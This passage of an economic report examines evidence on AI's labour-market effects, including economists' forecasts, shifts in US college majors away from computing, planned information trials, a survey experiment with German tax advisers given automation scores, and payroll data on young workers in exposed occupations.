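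Data from AI companies also suggest that models manage shorter tasks in real work than METR's trend implies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared task lengths estimated from METR's trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, so real work may not simply follow METR's trend after a delay. The slow scenario's software benchmark therefore looks close or already met, but it is less certain that AI will meet the moderate one by 2030. Software is also only one part of each scenario, and coding tests don't measure what robots can do.

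Economists' forecasts might not change much even if they thought rapid AI progress was more likely. In February 2026, a separate panel gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than the main survey had, but its economic forecasts were similar. By a rough calculation from the main survey's medians, raising the probability of rapid progress from 14% to 50% and changing nothing else would lower the forecast for participation in 2050 only from 58.3% to about 57%. A much larger change would require economists to revise their view of what capable AI does to employment.

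### Amodei's warning about entry-level office jobs

Some AI company leaders expect much larger effects. In May 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within five years.

Economists in the survey expected unemployment of 5% in 2030, or 6% if AI progress is rapid. AI experts were more pessimistic in the long run, but still expected only 8% in 2050 with rapid progress. The closest comparison to Amodei's claim about office jobs is the unemployment rate for people aged 20 to 24, which economists expected to be 9.5% in 2030, or 11% with rapid progress. This doesn't directly test his claim, because young people who can't find an office job may take other work or return to education.

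Amodei was also describing what could happen, while these figures are medians, so his warning is easier to compare with the pessimistic end of the economists' forecasts. Their range for participation in 2050 is wide, so they did not rule out severe disruption, but they clearly thought it much less likely than a reader of Amodei's warning might assume. Amodei may know more than they do about unreleased AI systems, though the survey suggests that such knowledge wouldn't settle most of the disagreement. US payroll data on young workers in exposed occupations provide an early check on the warning.

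### "We Must Act Now" and a sceptic's answer

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a short statement called "We Must Act Now". Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Cunningham organised it, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Two days later, the number of signatories was approaching 2,000, Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reports. The signatories included executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to KSAT's *Hundreds of economists say we must act now on AI's economic impact* (2026).

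The statement says that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. It mentions large-scale job losses as a risk and higher living standards as an opportunity. It also calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study these effects and steer AI towards complementing people.

The statement gives no probabilities and says only what "may" or "could" happen, so it does not show that economists have become much more pessimistic since the survey. An economist who gives rapid progress a 14% chance could sign it without changing any forecast. One signatory, Daron Acemoglu of MIT, estimated in 2024 that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. In a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists a month before the statement,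 eight expected no net change in jobs, five expected a net loss and three a net gain, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The sample is tiny, but the answers give no sign of a new consensus that AI will reduce employment.

John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, accepted that AI might have big effects but rejected the call to act. According to Axios, he objected that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine's development, and argued that the people who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. Acemoglu, by contrast, argues that AI needs to be redirected to complement people, because the current focus on artificial general intelligence is in effect an agenda for displacing them from meaningful work.

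Cochrane's objection is strongest against detailed rules based on one forecast, since the economists' forecast ranges were so wide. It is weaker against research, which the statement also calls for, or against unemployment insurance, which pays out only if people lose their jobs. Korinek, who is on leave at Anthropic, argues that societies had decades to adapt to steam but may have only a few years to adapt to AI, so waiting for certainty would mean acting too late. Most of the economists in the survey expected slower change, but few were certain of it.

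## Students who change their field of study because of AI

Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers* reports that 16% of the American students surveyed said they had changed their major, the main subject of their degree, because of AI's potential impact on jobs. Many more had considered it. Gallup and the Lumina Foundation conducted the survey in October 2025 with 1,433 students working towards an associate degree (usually two years) and 2,368 working towards a bachelor's degree (usually four). The table adds figures by sex and subject from Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026).

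| Group | Had given a change at least "a fair amount" of thought | Had changed |
|---|---|---|
| All students | 47% | 16% |
| Associate degree students | 56% | 19% |
| Bachelor's degree students | 42% | 13% |
| Men | 60% | 21% |
| Women | 38% | 12% |
| Technology students | 70% | 25% |
| Vocational students | 71% | 26% |

More than half of business, humanities and engineering students had also considered changing majors. Health care and natural science students were the least likely to have done so, at 34% each, according to Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *AI Pushing Students to Consider Changing Majors*.

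The figures for technology and vocational students refer to their current programme, not the one they left, so the quarter of technology students who switched because of AI were studying technology after the switch. Shibu (2026), in *A Growing Number of College Students Are Switching Majors*, reports that 26% of those who switched moved into the social sciences, 17% into business and 13% into technology. Courtney Brown of Lumina explained that some students enter technology because they see opportunities in AI, while others leave because they fear disruption. Social science and business graduates mostly do desk work that is exposed to AI, so many of these students were not simply looking for a job that AI can't do.

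Men's greater interest in computing explains little of the gap between the sexes, because few students in the sample study technology. If 13% of switchers went into technology and 25% of technology students are switchers, technology students are only about 8% of the sample.

The students came from an opt-in panel, so the 16% may not hold for students in general. They also attributed to AI a decision that may have had several causes, such as poor grades or a dull course, and some would have changed majors anyway.

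Official head counts can't confirm the 16%. The United States had 16.2 million undergraduates in fall 2025, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *Final Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), and 16% of just 10 million of them would be 1.6 million people. Computer science, which has shrunk sharply, lost about 26,000 bachelor's students that year. The 16% and the computer science figure could still both be right, because students who enter a field offset those who leave it in a head count.

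### Enrolment in computing, health and the trades

The Clearinghouse is a nonprofit that collects enrolment records from colleges. Those colleges enrol about 97% of students at US degree-granting institutions in the federal aid system. The table shows changes from the same term a year earlier. It combines the fall 2025 report with the National Student Clearinghouse's *Final Spring Enrollment Trends* (2026) and *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). The fall 2025 figures for computing and health are Clearinghouse data reported in Built In's *The Computer Science Degree is Losing Its Luster* and CC Daily's *Community colleges again lead enrollment increases* (2025).

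| Term | Computing, four-year colleges | Computing, two-year colleges | Health subjects | All undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall 2025 | −8.1% | −5.8% (preliminary) | +10.1% at two-year colleges (preliminary) | +1.2% |
| Spring 2026 | −8.4% | −11.2% | +6.0% to +7.1% | +1.3% |
| Fall 2026 (preliminary) | −12.4% | −12.3% | +6.2% at four-year colleges, +4.3% at two-year colleges | +0.6% |

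According to preliminary figures, the number of computing undergraduates at four-year colleges has fallen by about a fifth in two years. Students have not turned away from college as a whole, even though 46% of American adults expect AI to make degrees less important. In the Gallup survey, 14% of bachelor's students said preparing for AI and other new technology was an important reason for enrolling.

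Computer science lost more students than any other computing subject. It had 148,886 bachelor's students in 2018, 232,539 in 2024 and 206,442 in 2025, according to MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026). Enrollment in 2025 was still 39% higher than in 2018. The subject also had more students in fall 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, than in fall 2025, so students did not leave as soon as chatbots could write code.

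Changes in students' choices usually appear in the number of new students before they appear in total enrolment. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* covers departments in the United States and Canada that award PhDs in computing. At 83 departments with complete records since 2020, the number of new computer science majors fell by 12.9%, from 23,712 in 2024 to 20,664 in 2025. But the association also reports a 1.2% rise in new bachelor's students in a wider comparison of 95 departments, which includes computer engineering and information programmes. Either the extra departments did better or some students chose a related subject instead of computer science. The wider comparison suggests that new students were not abandoning computing at research universities as of 2025.

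Enrolment has not fallen in other subjects exposed to AI as it has in computer science. Business enrolment rose in fall 2025, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *Higher Ed Enrollment Continues Its Comeback After Pandemic-Era Dip* (2025). The Clearinghouse also reports that data science and data analytics grew quickly, to nearly 80,000 students.

*College students are voting with their feet on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs looked for a broader pattern across more than 180 majors. They used census data to find which occupations each major's recent graduates worked in, then averaged the estimated risk that AI would displace workers in those occupations. Students shifted towards lower-risk majors in 2025–26, a pattern the economists did not find before 2024–25. Computer science and computer programming each lost more than 10%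 of their students, while health care and engineering gained about 3% on average.

This result is better evidence than survey answers, but computing majors may account for much of it. Goldman's index also ranks statistics and decision sciences among the riskiest majors, but data science, which teaches similar skills, is growing. Repeating the analysis without computing majors would show whether students respond to AI risk in general or mainly to bad news about programmers.

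Some students may also be leaving the computer science major but still taking courses in the subject. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) reports that Northwestern University has fewer incoming computer science majors but teaches computer science to more students from other departments, and is trying to hire three more professors in the field. A psychology student who adds a minor in AI still counts as a psychology student in enrolment figures by major.

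Enrolment in skilled trades programmes is growing too. At two-year colleges, it rose by 10.4% in mechanic and repair programmes and by 8.3% in engineering technologies in fall 2025, according to CC Daily's preliminary figures. AI could have contributed, since chatbots can't do physical work. But the number of students in community college certificate programmes, which are short and often vocational, has risen every year since fall 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and was 28.3% higher by fall 2025. Enrolment growth at the most vocational two-year colleges also slowed to 2.8% in spring 2026, although worry about AI showed little sign of fading.

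### Other reasons for the fall in computing

Connecticut Public (2026) reports that Matthew Holsapple, who directs research at the Clearinghouse, named both layoffs at technology companies and AI's growing ability to code as influences on students. The two are hard to separate even in principle. A student who leaves computer science because last year's graduates can't find work is reacting to the job market, whether AI, high interest rates or earlier overhiring weakened it. US payroll data on young software developers give some idea of how much AI contributed to that weakness.

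Computer science enrollment also fell sharply before generative AI existed. After the dot-com crash, the number of new majors at PhD-granting departments fell from 15,958 in fall 2000 to 7,915 in fall 2007 (Schaffhauser, 2008, *Further Declines in Computer Science, but Turnaround May Be on the Horizon*). The current decline is much smaller so far, and it also follows a long boom, so a weak job market alone might have caused it.

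Visa rules explain more of the decline among graduate students than among undergraduates. At the departments that the Computing Research Association tracks, the number of computer science master's students fell by about 26% in 2025, and international students make up more than half of new master's admissions at some of them. Only about 13% of computer science bachelor's students at the tracked departments come from abroad. If the share were similar at all four-year colleges, the number of international computer science undergraduates would have had to fall by more than half to produce the overall decline of 8.1%. But the number of international undergraduates across all subjects rose by 3.2% in fall 2025.

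Cost explains the level of degree people choose better than it explains their subject. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) links recent enrolment trends to affordability, limits on federal loans for graduate students, and uncertainty about AI in technology fields. Affordability and loan limits could help explain why master's enrolment fell by 3.7% in fall 2026 and why community colleges grew fastest. They explain less well why computing is shrinking while health is growing, because bachelor's degrees in the two subjects generally cost about the same at the same college.

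Enrolment also depends on how many places colleges offer. California Magazine attributes the dip in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, to a "supply-side constraint", which suggests too few places rather than too few applicants. At the University of Michigan, where MarketWatch reports a 48% fall, nearly 1,200 undergraduates took a single required course in early 2024, and teaching assistants could not help them all. A department under such strain has reasons to admit fewer students. In nursing, the shortage of places holds back growth, because full programmes can't take everyone who wants to switch.

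Some computer science students leave college instead of switching to another subject. Of those who started a bachelor's degree in fall 2024, 85.0% were still studying a year later, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* (2026). This was the lowest share among the ten largest majors, compared with 93.1% in engineering. It was also 1.3 percentage points lower than for computer science students who started in 2022, a decline too small to explain much of the fall in enrolment.

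AI is probably an important cause of the undergraduate decline. Visa rules and cost explain it poorly, and its timing matches worsening news about AI and programming jobs. It is unknown how much students would have reacted to the layoffs alone.

### A bet on the job market in four years

A student who started a bachelor's degree in fall 2026 will normally graduate in 2030. METR estimates that the length of software tasks AI can do doubles every 3.6 months. If that rate continues, the length will double about 12 times before the student graduates. An 18-year-old has to choose one field when even economists who study AI's effect on work gave very wide ranges for it.

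Students who enrolled in early autumn 2022 chose their subject a few weeks before ChatGPT came out. Many of those who chose computer science graduated in 2026 into a weak market for new programmers. Because a degree takes several years, the number of graduates can also rise while the number of new students falls. At the Computing Research Association's 83 departments, a record 32,266 people earned a bachelor's degree in computer science in 2025, 12.8% more than the year before.

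Like students, colleges have to guess which fields will be in demand. A small for-profit college in Salt Lake City renamed itself the Neumont College of Computer Science in 2017 and went back to Neumont University in 2025. Its chief executive, Aaron Reed, told MarketWatch that falling enrolment and renewed demand could eventually create a shortage of qualified graduates. Reed has a financial interest in this argument because his college sells computer science degrees, but the argument is standard in economics, where it is known as the cobweb model.

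Suppose that 1,000 people a year graduate in a field and start on $80,000. AI then lowers the starting salary by $16,000 for any given number of graduates. For every 40 fewer graduates, competition among employers raises the salary by $1,000. New students consider only the current starting salary, and 30 fewer enrol for every $1,000 it is below $80,000. The table shows every fourth class, assuming everyone graduates on time.

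| Year | Graduates | Starting salary | New students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $64,000 | 520 |
| 4 | 520 | $76,000 | 880 |
| 8 | 880 | $67,000 | 610 |
| 12 | 610 | $73,750 | about 810 |

The field would eventually settle at about 730 graduates a year and a salary of $71,000. Until then, students keep overreacting to current salaries. Those who avoid the field in year 0 because it pays $64,000 miss out on the $76,000 it pays in year 4. The 880 who enrol after seeing that higher salary end up earning $67,000.

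The swings would be smaller in practice, because some students look beyond today's salary and employers can hire experienced workers or people with other degrees when graduates are scarce. A larger problem is that AI may continue to lower demand. If it takes another $16,000 off the salary by year 4, the 520 graduates will start on $60,000 rather than $76,000, and the students who stayed away will have been right. Scarcity helps graduates only if employers still want people to do the work. Medical students faced a similar choice when AI researchers predicted that radiologists would soon be unnecessary.

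Students may be reacting to changes in the job market faster than they used to. Pierfrancesco Mei, an economist at Goldman Sachs, told clients that shifts in what students study have usually taken a few years, because students first have to see how graduates fare and find it hard to change major late. Mei thinks this shift may be quicker because AI is so prominent in the news. A faster reaction would help if the news accurately predicts the job market in 2030, but it would make the overshoot worse if it doesn't.

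### Trials that give students information about AI

Information experiments can show whether beliefs about AI cause students to change subject, which enrolment figures can't. These experiments give facts to a random group of students and compare its choices with those of the other participants. Researchers registered three such trials with the American Economic Association between April and June 2026. The registry lists all three as in development, and none has posted results.

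The longest study, *Adapting to AI* (Chuan et al., 2026), will follow undergraduates at a large state university for up to ten years. The researchers plan to recruit 3,000 students and give half of them an interactive chart that ranks occupations by AI exposure and a chatbot that answers questions about AI and careers. The other half will get a chart of the same occupations in alphabetical groups and a chatbot that gives ordinary careers advice. This design separates the effect of the information about AI from the effect of spending time thinking about careers. The researchers will use university records to see which courses and majors the students choose, and employment data to see what jobs they later get.

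The registration gives 0.072 standard deviations as the smallest effect the trial could detect. The usual formula gives a figure closer to 0.10 for two groups of 1,500, though using the students' answers from before the experiment could improve the precision. If 13% of the comparison group changed major, an effect of 0.10 would mean a difference of about 3.4 percentage points. The trial could therefore miss a smaller effect that would still matter nationally.

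*AI Information and High School Students' College Major Choices* (Huang, Mao and Shi, 2026) describes a plan to assign 40 classrooms in China, with about 1,500 students, to read either about AI's possible effects on jobs and majors or about choosing a major in general. Assigning whole classrooms makes students in the comparison group less likely to hear the AI information from classmates, but it makes the results less precise because students in the same class tend to resemble each other. The main outcome is whether a student's intended field changes right after reading. This measure doesn't distinguish moves into computing from moves out of it, and it records students' intentions rather than their applications.

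*The Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Career Choice* (Cullen et al., 2026), a Danish trial, comes closest to separating exposure from job loss. The researchers planned to email more than 100,000 people who had recently finished high school or were about to. Each participant reads either that exposure to AI may improve job opportunities or that it may worsen them. Half of the participants, chosen independently of which message they read, also learn what share of tasks AI can already do by itself in two fields they are considering, such as gardening and economics.

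If students see exposure to AI as a threat, learning that economics is more exposed than they thought should make them favour gardening more, especially after they read the pessimistic message. After the optimistic message, the same information could make economics more attractive. Every participant reads one of the two messages, so the trial can compare the messages with each other but not with no message. The researchers may also link the answers to real applications and enrolment, which would show whether students do what they said they would.

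Even a large effect in one of these trials might not carry over to a national campaign. A trial would probably reach too few students to change the supply of graduates in a field, so a participant who avoids computing hardly affects anyone else's salary. If every student received and followed the same advice, the resulting shortage of graduates, as in the cobweb example, could make the advice wrong.

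## German tax advisers who were told how much of their work could be automated

The trials that give students information about AI have no results yet, but Brüll and colleagues have run a similar experiment with employers. They told German tax advisers how much of their profession's work computers could do, then asked about hiring, pay and profits. Surveys of American employers show what they expect, but not whether learning about automation would change their plans.

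### The survey and its four groups

Between November 2024 and April 2025, Brüll and colleagues invited everyone on Germany's official register of licensed tax advisers to an online survey, using more than 80,000 email addresses. After they removed retirees, professors and people who gave implausible answers, 1,736 respondents remained, about 2% of the addresses. The median firm had nine employees and took in about €1 million a year. The respondents broadly resembled the profession in age, sex and region, though people interested in AI may have been more likely to reply. That could distort the average answers, but it shouldn't bias the comparison between randomly chosen groups.

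The survey opened with a video from the president of the tax advisers' chamber. He said that ChatGPT could narrowly pass a tax clerk exam, and asked whether AI would put the profession out of work or solve its staff shortage. Respondents then estimated the percentage of core activities that machines could take over in four occupations. These were tax clerks, who mostly do bookkeeping and payroll; certified tax assistants, who are usually clerks with a further qualification; tax advisers, who are licensed to advise clients; and auditors, who check companies' accounts.

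Each respondent then had an equal chance of being assigned to one of four groups. The control group saw only a chart of their own estimates. The second group also saw official scores for clerks and assistants, the third for advisers and auditors, and the fourth for all four occupations. Everyone then entered their estimates again on a new screen, without being able to go back to the old ones, and answered questions about their firm.

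### Why a score of 100% doesn't mean that the job disappears

The official scores come from the Job-Futuromat, an online tool of the Institute for Employment Research (IAB), part of Germany's Federal Employment Agency. According to IAB's *Frequently Asked Questions (F.A.Q.)*, three coders separately researched whether a computer or computer-controlled machine could do each task fully automatically. An occupation's score is the percentage of its core tasks that a machine could do, so an occupation with seven core tasks, of which a machine could do four, scores 57%.

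That is the score for auditors. Tax advisers score 62%, certified tax assistants 80% and tax clerks 100%. Clerks score 100% because each of their core tasks, such as bookkeeping, payroll and VAT returns, follows fixed rules. Accounting software already supported this work before generative AI.

German firms still employ clerks and have trouble finding more, and factors the score leaves out help explain why. The score counts only core tasks, so decorating cakes, which IAB lists among a baker's "other tasks", doesn't affect the baker's score. It also gives every core task the same weight, however much of the week it takes up. A task counts as automatable if a suitable machine exists, even if a person is cheaper or more flexible.

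Some of the tax advisers said they still hire clerks because tax advice is a "people's business", in which clients want confidentiality and someone to explain things to them. Some clients hand over a year's receipts in a shoebox, and somebody has to make sense of them.

Researchers disagree about how well the scores predict employment. Brüll and colleagues cite German research in which occupations with higher scores tended to grow more slowly, although some highly automatable ones grew. iwd's *Mensch oder Maschine* (2019) argues that the scores fit job trends poorly because they underestimate how far occupations can adapt. Both positions can be right if the average relationship is weak and has many exceptions. Adaptation also seems to matter for pay. *Technologischer Wandel und Löhne* (Bachmann, Demir and colleagues, 2026) reports that German pay rose in occupations whose tasks changed and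 stagnated in those that kept a lot of routine work.

### How far the advisers revised their estimates

Almost everyone's first estimates were below the official scores. The last column of the table shows how much seeing all four scores raised the estimates, on average.

| Occupation | Official score | Respondents who guessed lower | Average rise in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax clerk | 100% | 99.3% | 13.1 points |
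| Certified tax assistant | 80% | 93.9% | 12.2 points |
| Tax adviser | 62% | 97.7% | 9.1 points |
| Auditor | 57% | 89.1% | 9.3 points |

For clerks, any answer below 100% counts as too low, so the figures for the other three occupations are better evidence than the clerks' 99.3% that employers underestimate the official scores.

Brüll and colleagues describe learning as a weighted average:

new estimate = (1 − *a*) × old estimate + *a* × official score

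Here *a* is the weight a person gives to the new information. Someone who guesses 40% for clerks, sees the score of 100% and gives it a weight of 0.2 moves to 52%. If people learn this way, those who were furthest off should move the most. That happened for clerks and assistants, but hardly at all for tax advisers, the occupation of most respondents. They raised their estimate for tax advisers by a similar amount however far off they had been.

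The formula doesn't explain the whole rise, even for clerks. In the group that saw all four scores, the estimated weight was about 0.12, which could raise an estimate of 0% by only 12 points, yet the average rise was 13.1 points. The weight is imprecise, but some of the rise may have been a general reaction to hearing that experts give high numbers.

Another result supports this. Among people with the same first estimate for clerks, those who saw only the scores for advisers and auditors raised that estimate by almost nine points more than those who saw the scores for clerks and assistants. Respondents may have found a score of 100% too extreme to believe, while a score of 62% for licensed advisers may have led them to think clerks' work was more automatable than they had first assumed.

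### Higher expected profits and unchanged hiring plans

Brüll and colleagues measured how beliefs affect plans using only the change in beliefs caused by the random assignment. In the simplest version of this method, if the information raises estimates by 10 points and expected revenue by 2 points, each one-point rise in the estimate adds 0.2 points to expected revenue. The table gives the effects for the average change in beliefs among people who saw all four scores.

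| Answer or action | Control group | Effect of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Change in revenue through AI | +12.2% | +1.6 points |
| Change in profit through AI | +10.4% | +2.6 points |
| Change in costs through AI | +1.7% | no clear effect |
| Change in hourly pay in the next 12 months | +6.3% | +0.3 points |
| Planned hiring up to 2027, as a share of staff | 13.6% | no clear effect |
| Dismissals up to 2027 if machines could do the tasks, as a share of staff | 23.1% | no clear effect |
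| Firm posted a vacancy, April to August 2025 | 1.3% | no clear effect |
| Firm plans training or investment in automation | 76% | about +5 points |
| Respondent sees automation as an opportunity | 72% | +5.4 points |

The information raised expected growth in revenue per hour most for junior staff, by 7.3 points for clerks and 5.8 for assistants, compared with 3.6 for tax advisers and 4.1 for auditors. It also made respondents more likely to say that automation was creating new kinds of work, such as writing instructions for AI systems (up 4.8 points) and supporting legal software (up 3.9 points).

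The 23.1% for dismissals comes from a hypothetical question about what respondents would do with their staff if automation could replace tasks. The choices were to give people new tasks or dismiss them. The figure is therefore not a forecast that firms will shrink, even though it exceeds the 13.6% for planned hiring. In a firm with nine employees, 23.1% is only about two people over three years.

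The lack of an overall effect on hiring may hide different effects for different occupations. People planned to hire less when the information convinced them that clerks' work was more automatable, while higher estimates for the other occupations went with slightly more planned hiring, though those effects could be due to chance. Brüll and colleagues advise against interpreting these results separately, because the information changed beliefs about all four occupations at once.

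The vacancy figures are the only check on actual hiring, and they are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.19 percentage points to a rise of 0.50, which is wide compared with a starting level of 1.3%. The information could have reduced the number of firms with a vacancy by a seventh or raised it by more than a third.

The 1.3% is also oddly low. A nine-person firm that plans to hire the equivalent of 13.6% of its staff over three years would hire about 1.2 people. If such firms spread their hiring evenly, about one in seven would hire someone in any four months. Either the data missed most vacancies or many firms recruit without advertising.

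The financial answers are rough as well. If revenue rises by 12.2% and costs by only 1.7%, a typical firm's profit should grow much faster than its revenue, but respondents on average expected profit to grow more slowly. Only about 850 people answered these questions, and most of them probably guessed, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than their size.

### Fixed fees and too few clerks

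Because of the government's fee schedule, a tax firm that saves time gains only if clients are already waiting. Suppose a clerk earns €45,000 a year and keeps the books of 50 clients, who each pay a fixed €1,500. The clerk brings in €75,000, which leaves the firm €30,000 after the clerk's pay. If software lets the clerk handle 55 clients, revenue rises by 10% to €82,500, and what is left after pay rises by 25% to €37,500. If no new clients come, the clerk has about 9% of the week free and the firm earns nothing extra.

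Without the fee schedule, rival firms with the same software might cut their prices, and clients would get much of the benefit. Limits on advertising and on who may enter the profession reduce competition further. Some documents, including certain filings for limited companies, must by law come from a licensed adviser, so clients can't do everything themselves with a chatbot.

The shortage of staff makes the first outcome in the example more likely than the second, because a firm that can't replace the people who leave has little reason to dismiss anyone when software saves time. In 2023, Germany had more than 3.5 vacancies for every unemployed tax clerk and about two for every unemployed tax adviser. Lünendonk's *Zukunft der Steuerberatung* (2025) reports that more than half of tax advisers are over 50 and barely 3% are under 30. So few are under 30 partly because it takes a long time to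 qualify. Clerks, for example, need eight years of experience before they can take the tax adviser exam, according to Schambeck (2026). But many advisers will retire in the next 15 years.

The same shortage makes the small effect on pay surprising, because clerks who are hard to replace and bring in more revenue should be able to ask for higher pay. Brüll and colleagues conclude that firms intend to keep most of the gain. They cite a study of German architects and engineers, who also had fixed fees. When the government unexpectedly raised those fees by 10%, the owners' income rose by 8% but their employees' pay did not rise.

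The evidence from the tax firms is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The question about pay covered only the next 12 months, while the question about profit had no time limit. An owner who expects AI to raise profits by 2030 could plan to share them with staff after those 12 months. The control group already expected pay to rise by 6.3% in a year, so the shortage may have been pushing wages up with or without AI.

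A bigger risk for the firms is that clients might stop paying for work that software can do. The fee schedule sets the price of bookkeeping, but clients don't have to buy it. Payroll and bookkeeping bring in roughly 28% to 35% of revenue, depending on the type of practice, according to a survey of the profession presented by the software company DATEV. Clients with simple accounts could do some of this work themselves, in which case automation would leave the firm worse off instead of better off.

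Employers without fixed fees or a severe shortage of staff may react differently. Euro Security's *German Bitkom* reports a survey of companies in general by Bitkom, the German digital industry's trade association. Among those already using AI, 28% expected it to reduce their workforce, by 7% on average, while 9% expected it to increase their workforce, by 9% on average. Another 57% expected no effect. If these companies were the same size, the expected changes would reduce their total employment by just over 1%.

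### Two earlier experiments with workers

Two earlier experiments gave workers similar information but reached different results on retraining. Lergetporer and colleagues used an older version of the same official scores to tell German workers the figure for their own occupation. Golin and Rauh (2023), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, told American workers how likely people in their occupation were to lose their job to automation within ten years. These figures were the average guesses of other workers in a May 2020 survey, not a measure of technology. The researchers told some participants that the figures came from expert economists at Oxford and told others that they came from people like them.

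| | German tax advisers | German workers | US workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | November 2024 to April 2025 | May and June 2022 | March and April 2022 |
| Respondents | 1,736 | 3,012 | 4,284 |
| Information | Official scores for two or four occupations | Official score for own occupation | Other workers' average estimate of the risk of job loss |
| Training plans | More firms planned training | Workers more likely to retrain | No clear effect |
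| Political views | Not asked | No change in views on training policy | More support for redistribution |

When Lergetporer and colleagues told workers how automatable their occupation was, the workers became more interested in further training, and their stated likelihood of retraining for a new occupation within two years rose by 3.4 percentage points, from 27.1%. They also became willing to give up slightly more pay during a course, 10.9% instead of 9.6%. But the occupations they said they would retrain for were no less automatable than those the control group chose. They had learned the score for their own occupation and probably had little idea of the scores for others.

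The American workers thought on average that they had a 35% chance of losing their job, or not finding one, because of automation within ten years. The information they were given was therefore good news for some and bad news for others. Golin and Rauh found that bad news didn't make people more likely to plan to retrain or change occupation. Those who heard a figure at least 50 percentage points above their own estimate were 9.3 points more likely to intend to join a union or stay in one, and the average income tax rate they favoured rose by four points. It made little difference whether workers were told the figure came from experts or from ordinary workers.

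An ordinary survey would have given a misleading answer about whether fear of automation makes workers plan to retrain. In the American control group, workers who feared automation more were much more likely to plan to retrain, but making workers more afraid didn't increase such plans. One possible explanation is that people who dislike their job both expect to lose it and want to leave it.

Retraining plans may have changed in Germany and not in the United States because participants were given different types of information. People who learn that a machine can do 75% of their tasks may expect their job to change and see new skills as useful, while those who learn that their job may disappear could look for protection instead. Training is also easier to afford in Germany, where the Federal Employment Agency can cover up to the full cost of longer courses, depending on the size of the company.

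The political results are harder to compare. Lergetporer and colleagues asked only about training, such as making it compulsory for people in affected occupations, which 62.5% of the control group already supported. They didn't ask about income tax or a basic income, where the American answers changed most. German workers might have changed their answers to those questions too.

Employers' support can affect whether workers carry out their training plans. In the German survey of workers, 45% named a lack of employer support as an obstacle to training, and about the same share named money. Three quarters of the tax firms planned training or investment in automation even without being told how much of their work could be automated, so their staff may find it easier than most workers to act on their intentions.

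### AI in tax firms since the survey

Across the three experiments, only the vacancy check on the tax firms shows what people did months later. Respondents answered minutes after seeing a number that researchers presented as authoritative, and some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The tax advisers' interest in AI was at least partly real. Among those who had never heard of AI tools for tax work, 81% of the control group clicked on a link to learn about them, and the information raised this share by 2.4 percentage points.

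The official scores describe the technology of 2022, so they were already old when the tax advisers saw them. *Digitalisierung der Arbeitswelt* reports that scores rose most between 2019 and 2022 for expert occupations, partly because of generative AI, although less skilled occupations still have the highest scores. A new assessment would probably put tax advisers above 62% and auditors above 57%, but the clerks' score can't go any higher.

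AI has improved a great deal since the survey closed in April 2025. At the time, tax advisers mostly knew chatbots that answered questions, and more than two thirds of the smallest firms never used generative AI. In August 2026, the German Association of Tax Advisers published *Vom Chatbot zum digitalen Sachbearbeiter* ("From chatbot to digital clerk"; Böke and Stalla, 2026), an article about AI agents that carry out work in tax firms. The profession's chamber, BStBK, maintains that AI supports human advisers and doesn't replace them. This position concerns the chamber's members, who are licensed advisers, and hardly addresses their clerks.

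Firms that already used generative AI regularly may be a better guide to how the profession will act as adoption spreads. After seeing the scores, these firms planned somewhat fewer dismissals but also somewhat less hiring, while other firms' plans hardly changed. Brüll and colleagues describe the differences between the groups as small, so this is only weak evidence. If the pattern holds more widely, school leavers hoping to become clerks would find fewer openings.

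## Young workers in exposed occupations in US payroll data

The German tax firms that already used AI regularly planned slightly less hiring and slightly fewer dismissals. American payroll records also show low hiring, but mainly of the youngest workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed occupations.

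Their records come from ADP, which runs payroll for firms that together have more than 26 million US employees. They followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and counted 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups, using the exposure scores that GPT-4 produced for Eloundou and colleagues. Plumbers and home health aides are in the least exposed group, nurses and schoolteachers in the middle one, and lawyers in the second most exposed. The most exposed group includes software developers, accountants and customer service representatives.

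### How the 19% is calculated

| Workers in the ADP sample | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All ages, all occupations | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed group | +4% |
| Aged 22–25, three less exposed groups | +10% |
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed groups | −11% |
| Aged 22–25, all occupations | −2% |
| Aged 35–49, two most exposed groups | +10% |

The number of young people working in the two most exposed groups of occupations fell 11% between November 2022 and June 2026. If it had grown as it did in other occupations, it would have risen 10%. That is a shortfall of 19% (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), compared with 15% in July 2025. Earlier versions of the study reported 13% and then 16%, but those figures came from a model that adjusted for changes at each firm, so they can't be compared directly with the 19%.

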